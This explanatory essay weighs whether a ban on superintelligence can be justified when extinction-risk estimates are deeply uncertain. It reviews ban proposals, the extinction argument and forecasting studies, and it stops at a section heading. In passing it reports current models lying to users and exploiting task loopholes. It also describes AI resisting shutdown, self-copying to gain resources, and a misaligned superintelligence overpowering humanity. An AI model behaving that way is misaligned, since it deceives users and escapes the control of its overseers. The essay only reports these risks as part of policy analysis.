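# Whether a ban on developing superintelligence can be justified when the key probabilities are deeply uncertain

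## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and what is uncertain about the case for it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only match humans at those tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence. Since 2025, researchers, public figures and legislators have proposed that governments forbid this, mainly because they fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Informed people's estimates of the extinction risk range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and they have no agreed method for settling who is right. Whether a ban can be justified therefore depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how to make decisions when the probabilities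 are disputed.

A law against superintelligence could be a permanent ban, a conditional ban or a pause. A permanent ban lasts until a legislature repeals it, so those who want to resume development must win a vote. A conditional ban lifts once stated conditions hold, for instance once scientists agree that the work can go ahead safely, so they must show that the conditions hold. A pause ends on a set date or after some event that people expect to happen, so they mostly have to wait. The differences can be small in practice. A condition that nobody can meet makes a ban effectively permanent, and a pause that ends when an agency has written its rules may last for years if the agency is slow.

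### Three proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter of October 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. Its tens of thousands of signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and lifting the prohibition has "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific agreement nor public support would be enough alone to end the ban. The organisers' own polling, which the blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. The text doesn't specify how to test for public buy-in, what share of scientists would count as broad agreement, or who would judge either matter, and people who signed it may have had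 quite different bans in mind.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could be fatal, published a much fuller design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. This conditional ban works mainly by limiting the computation used to train AI models, measured in arithmetic operations. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The treaty would also limit research, because better algorithms can produce a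 more capable model from the same computation, and inspectors would track specialised AI chips.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models, but it would ban training at scales that companies had already reached by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been over the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training it takes for dangerous abilities to appear. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, surrendering the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

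The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times MIRI's threshold. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20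 years in prison.

How much such a law forbids depends on small differences in wording. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI as well. According to reports, the bill introduced three weeks later uses only "exceeds". Even that wording would cover a system somewhat better than people in most domains, which falls short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

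Another clause would cover less capable systems. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that the sponsors had described today's models as able to automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI already in use. A press release does not settle how a court would read the clause, but the objection has some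 support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. Joey Cappelletti, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) reported that Sanders plans to try in January with a Senate majority behind him. A new bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control"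 AI. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

A government that waited for a superintelligence to appear before enforcing a ban might act too late. In practice, a ban therefore forbids work that could lead to superintelligence, such as large training runs, certain lines of research, or building systems with worrying abilities. Some of that work is useful in itself, and some of it might never have led to superintelligence.

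### The argument from extinction

Scher and colleagues start from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Roughly, the argument has five steps, each of which could be wrong. First, companies will build superintelligence if nobody stops them, perhaps within years, once AI does much of the research. Progress could stall before then. Second, developers do not write a model's goals by hand, so automated training may leave it with goals they never intended, though training may turn out to instil the right ones well enough. Third, researchers will not solve this problem, known as alignment, before the first superintelligence arrives. They might, however, particularly if AI helps them too. Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to overpower humanity. This is uncertain because intelligence may not convert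 so easily into physical power, and people would have AI defences of their own. Fifth, the superintelligence would use its power in a way that kills everyone, either to prevent humans from making a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else, although it might have reasons to leave people alive.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the five links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives every link a 90% chance gets about 59% for the conclusion, while someone who gives every link 25% gets about 0.1%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, but it shows how moderate disagreements about each link can lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of 600.

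Besides extinction through misaligned AI, Scher and colleagues mention war, mass unemployment, engineered pathogens and extreme concentrations of power as grounds for a ban. They point out that a person might support a halt for these reasons without worrying about misalignment. But they think humanity could probably survive these other dangers, so the argument for stopping altogether rests mainly on the risk of extinction.

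### What nobody knows

Even with a firm answer about extinction, other things would remain uncertain, including whether and when superintelligence will arrive. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Superintelligence might follow within months, years later, or never. A ban now would give up useful work for protection nobody needs yet if superintelligence is far off, but there may be little time left to set one up if it is close.

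It is also uncertain whether people could control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point to the failures of current models, which lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures are evidence about today's training methods, but it is unclear how far that evidence applies to a system much more capable than its makers. Controlling such a system could be harder or easier than the failures suggest.

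The size of the benefits is just as unclear. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, expects more capable AI to accelerate medical breakthroughs and scientific research, improve productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also looks forward to medical breakthroughs, and he says the bill would not pause all AI. So the disagreement is partly over how many of these benefits require superintelligence and how many would come from systems a ban would still allow. The answer depends on the proposal, because proposals differ in which systems they would forbid.

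The speed of safety research is also uncertain, and it determines how long a conditional ban would last and whether the delay would make superintelligence any safer. A ten-year delay would help a great deal if solving alignment takes eight years, but perhaps very little if it takes eighty or is impossible.

The last unknown is what a ban would do. It might stop the dangerous work, move it to other countries or secret laboratories, or give too much power to whoever enforces it. People's views on this do not follow from their views on the danger. Someone who is nearly sure that superintelligence would be uncontrollable may still oppose an American ban because they believe China would continue the work. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may favour a ban because they expect it to work and think less capable systems could provide most of the benefits.

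### Kinds of uncertainty

The word "probability" can mean either a frequency or a credence, and the two are easily confused. A frequency is how often something happens in a series of similar cases, as when a fair die lands on six about one time in six. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim. A juror may be 90% sure that the defendant is guilty, even though there was only one crime. Estimates of extinction from AI are credences, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency.

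The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the chances or measure them from experience, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can do neither. An insurer that covers ten thousand similar houses against fire faces risk, while the founder of a company that sells something entirely new faces uncertainty.

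Deep uncertainty is a later and broader term for when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. A city choosing the height of a sea wall for the year 2150 faces deep uncertainty. A government choosing a policy on superintelligence faces it in all three respects, because experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, have no shared model of how training shapes a system's goals, and differ on how to weigh the interests of future generations against those of people alive today.

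The standard way to choose when outcomes are uncertain is to compare the expected value of each option. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, or EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $10. The calculation requires a number for every p and every v, and under deep uncertainty people lack or dispute these numbers. Anyone can use their own credences and get an answer, but it is less obvious that the answer should bind people whose credences differ.

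### Three senses of "justified"

To call a ban justified may mean that its expected value is higher than that of any alternative, including a pause, ordinary regulation and going ahead. This claim is demanding because it requires probabilities, or at least a range of probabilities across which the ban is always the best option. Some supporters of the bill hold views that would fit it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

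A ban may also be justified in the weaker sense that a reasonable decision rule supports it. Households that insure against fire pay more in premiums, on average, than they get back. This is reasonable because they would rather lose a little every year than risk losing everything. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a December speech in which Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He was reasoning in the same way, and he needed no particular probability to do it. But reasonable rules can conflict. If one favours a ban and another favours going ahead, both choices are defensible in this sense.

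Legitimacy is a separate issue, since it concerns the right to impose a decision on people who reject it. A surgeon has no right to operate on a competent patient against the patient's will, even though the operation may be the best treatment. A law that a parliament passes by a fair vote can be legitimate and still be a mistake. Both developing superintelligence and banning it raise the question of legitimacy. Companies that go ahead expose billions of people to a danger they never accepted, while a ban withholds possible cures from patients who might have accepted the risk. Of the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus bears on how dangerous the work is, and public buy-in bears on whether anyone has the right to proceed with it.

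## What do forecasters estimate, and why have they not converged?

People often call their estimate of the danger from AI their "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker, and that there is no standard method for calculating the number. The best-known figures are personal judgments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for Yann LeCun and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. It also lists about 50% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper splits doom into four component probabilities, but it chooses them to fit totals that experts had already announced, so they don't independently support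 those totals.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave TIME a figure of 50% in October 2026 and cautioned against reading it as precise. He thinks that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. A forecaster may give a number near 50% simply because they don't know.

Forecasting researchers have tried to improve on such figures by defining the outcome and the date in advance, rewarding careful reasoning, and making people who disagree argue with each other.

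### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for two outcomes: "catastrophe", in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction", in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

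| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The choice of outcome matters almost as much as the choice of forecaster. The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 (12%) is four times their figure for extinction (3%), and the superforecasters' is nearly six times theirs. For the same outcome, the experts' figures are six to eight times the superforecasters'. Both 12% and 3% are correct reports of the experts' forecasts in the tournament, but they refer to different outcomes.

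The format of a question can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, and people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee wrote in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views.

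Nobody will know for decades whether forecasts about 2100 were accurate, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts gave it 0.24%. Both figures are well below the medians for their groups. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world, these results favour the lower estimates. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' lead on this measure also came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

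Even the low forecasters took the danger seriously. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But the groups still disagreed on the probabilities, and few participants changed their minds in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

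By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

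Despite the overall parity, experts did better than superforecasters on the four questions about AI's performance on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The median expert had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

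Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, so neither group can claim that its general skill or specialist knowledge produced better forecasts. The result is much weaker evidence about extinction. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions therefore mostly rewarded people who expected the world to go on as before. That expectation is useful in most years, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster would foresee a break with the past. The institute also found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

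If humanity survives to 2100, even that outcome will give a neutral observer almost no reason to trust one group more than the other. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03.

The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk somewhat, because they thought extinction more likely if powerful AI came soon. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the two groups would still differ by a factor of six if both became sure that AGI was coming.

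### Forecasts since ChatGPT

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament called this a "catastrophe", as distinct from extinction. The panel answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

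In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

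In the same survey, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to a less extreme AI disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. In the tournament, the groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a larger ratio for extinction than for catastrophe. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about how severe a disaster would become.

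Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI's general importance. The panel forecast where AI would stand in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered twice rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months without an organised debate. Both groups also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

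*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the latest large survey of AI researchers, was published in a journal in October 2025, but its 2,778 respondents had answered two years earlier. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those outcomes could include some other than extinction, so the result is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%. The respondents know the technology well, but most had no particular training in forecasting.

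### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results blamed the lack of convergence on the format. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

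*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project that the institute had already run by the time Alexander's post appeared in July 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

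The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute.

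All of this concerned one "ultimate question", whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined that as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than many definitions, because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and comfortable.

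| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

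Disagreement about whether AI would kill even the last survivors on remote islands explains only a small part of the dispute between the two camps. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The researchers describe these forecasts as closer than the earlier 0.12% and 20%. The ratio between them is smaller, but the gap in percentage points is wider.

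### Did they misunderstand each other?

Each side seems to have understood the other's arguments, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the stalemate. After the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the answers matched well. Skeptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories should not count for much without real examples. Concerned participants attributed the same points to them. Skeptics could likewise explain the concerned side's arguments that alignment is a hard technical problem, that competition discourages caution, and that systems with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence).

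The match was not perfect. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that *survival* would require many things to go right, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics had left this claim out of their account of the other side. This omitted point may matter most. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of one half, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with the same probability, the chance of extinction is about 97%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every step and still reach opposite estimates because they disagree about what happens by default.

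Other evidence does seem to favour ignorance as an explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements but gave no probabilities. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or better, and people less familiar with safety concepts tended to be less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than oneself) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

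Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's own experiment weighs against unfamiliarity as the explanation. Participants were randomly assigned one of four texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and none of the texts clearly changed opinions. The experiment was limited, since participants read for only a few minutes and only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent about 80 hours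 on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

### How much could events by 2030 settle?

A second explanation is that the camps expect different things from AI in the next few years. If so, each should be able to name an event that would bring their estimates together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the 33 most promising into questions, most of which would be answerable by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions went on to a longer round.

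For each crux C, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of the ultimate outcome U if it did. The researchers worked out the rest:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the estimate must rise to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8 = 29.7%. They also describe a skeptic who starts at 1% and considers an alarming event that also has a 20% chance. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

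The researchers calculated two scores from such numbers. The "value of information" measures how much one person should expect to change their mind on learning the answer. It is zero if the answer makes no difference, as with one skeptic who would have stayed at 3% whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured a hundred people. The "value of discrimination" measures how much two people should expect the answer to change the gap between their estimates. A crux can score high on the first and low on the second if the answer would move both people in the same direction.

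The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would worry more if evaluators found this, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory. Concerned participants would worry less if evaluators didn't, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

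Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's belief today is the average of the beliefs they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by the probability of that answer. Suppose the two people in the examples above were considering the same event. Their gap is 24 points today, and it would fall below 3 points if the event happened and rise above 29 if it didn't. If both give the event a 20% chance, the average of those two gaps is again 24. When two people give a crux the same probability, learning the answer won't, on average, narrow their gap in percentage points. A good crux therefore needs people who disagree about how likely the event is. But *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament agreed much more about near-term developments in AI than about its risks.

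The skeptics' low starting point limited the scores as well. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The camps were also unsure about different things. The best cruxes for the concerned group were mostly about progress in alignment research, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Better questions may exist, and the researchers did not measure the combined effect of several surprises, which might be large. The evidence suggests that near-term expectations explain a modest part of the disagreement, and that most of it will probably remain in 2030.

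### Agreement over a thousand years

The two camps' estimates were much closer when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and counted more kinds of harm. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that at least one of three things would happen: AI would cause human extinction, misaligned AI would cause the human population to fall by half, or AI would cause average human well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

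Much of this disagreement is about timing. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100. The median skeptic put the probability at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. It is less clear why these obstacles would last for centuries after AI had overtaken humans at nearly all cognitive work, and the institute lists this as an open question.

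The skeptics therefore put much of the danger after 2100, a period the ultimate question did not cover. If they spread their 30% evenly, it would come to about 3.5% per century. However, the agreement is partly due to the wider list of harms. The researchers changed the outcomes as well as the period, and a skeptic who gives 30% to this list may still think extinction very unlikely. The dates matter as much as the totals to the case for a ban, because someone who expects the danger in 2450 has little reason to stop development in the 2020s.

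### Worldviews and the choice of participants

The skeptics and the concerned gave different dates because they had different ideas of how the world usually works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world tends to change slowly. The concerned started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and they expected humanity to fare badly once something more intelligent appeared. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future.

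Another commenter on the institute's summary objected that this might not be a general difference in outlook. If concerned participants trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. In the 2022 tournament, however, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is in general, though it doesn't show which view is more accurate.

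Social influence may also keep the camps from converging. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may reasonably treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, or they may just be following their friends. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimate is a plain error about other people, but the pattern of forecasts is also what one would expect from someone who sincerely thinks the danger is a few decades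 away. A skeptic who forecasts 0.1% is just as unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

Alexander's own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%. The tournament's results looked trustworthy and put the figure far lower, so Alexander moved to 20–25% but could not honestly go further. Alexander had read some of the skeptics' arguments, through McCluskey's account, and found them weak. People can know what the other side thinks and still hardly change their estimates, because how they judge an argument already depends on the outlook in dispute.

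The choice of participants affects the size of the gap more than its persistence. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the difference between 0.12% and 20% describes those two groups, not forecasters or AI experts in general. The tournament's sample was also selective, though less deliberately. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members have long worked on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas. A different selection of experts might well have produced a different median. In LEAP, which recruits more widely, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even when they assumed rapid progress, while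 the tournament's AI experts had given 12% with no such assumption.

Differences in worldview, and in the long-term expectations that go with them, are the best-supported explanation for why 22 people who understood each other reasonably well barely changed their forecasts in eight weeks. Selection can't explain it. But "worldview" is partly a name for whatever remains after researchers have ruled out other causes, and nobody has yet shown in an experiment that changing someone's worldview would change their forecasts.

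## Are these estimates reliable enough to guide government policy?

Since worldviews differ, forecasters are unlikely to give governments a single agreed figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use the estimates as they stand, whether by taking a median or by trusting whichever group seems more careful. They object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, above all on developing AI. They do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they are happy for academics and companies to make such forecasts.

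They write that a punter who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, but a government that acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public. They consider three ways a forecaster could support a probability and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

### Induction, deduction and judgment

Most of the probabilities people rely on are inductive, meaning they come from records of similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers of about the same age in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class, and the estimate is good if they resemble the new customer closely enough. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that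 killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

They accept that this is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. They think extinction from AI is much less like any past event.

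Even plentiful data can be of little use in estimating the risk of events far larger than any on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls followed a regular curve, and extended that curve to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take the figure very seriously. The curve held across a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate assumes it would hold across a further ten-millionfold range. If the curve bent down only slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

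Deduction starts from a model instead of a record of past events. A poker player can work out the chance of a flush from the contents of the deck. Researchers who study asteroids combine the two methods. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. For AI, some researchers assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain performs, and then make further assumptions about how much that is. Even if these assumptions were right, they would have no bearing on whether people could control the system.

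The remaining basis for these estimates is judgment. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament explained their numbers at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind the forecasts of what powerful AI would do. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

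Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the more basic objection that "AI" is too vague a term for the hazard and that it is unclear which outcomes would be "similarly bad". This is a fair criticism of casual talk about p(doom), but it applies less to the tournament, whose organisers defined extinction by the number of survivors.

### Two forecasters, F and G

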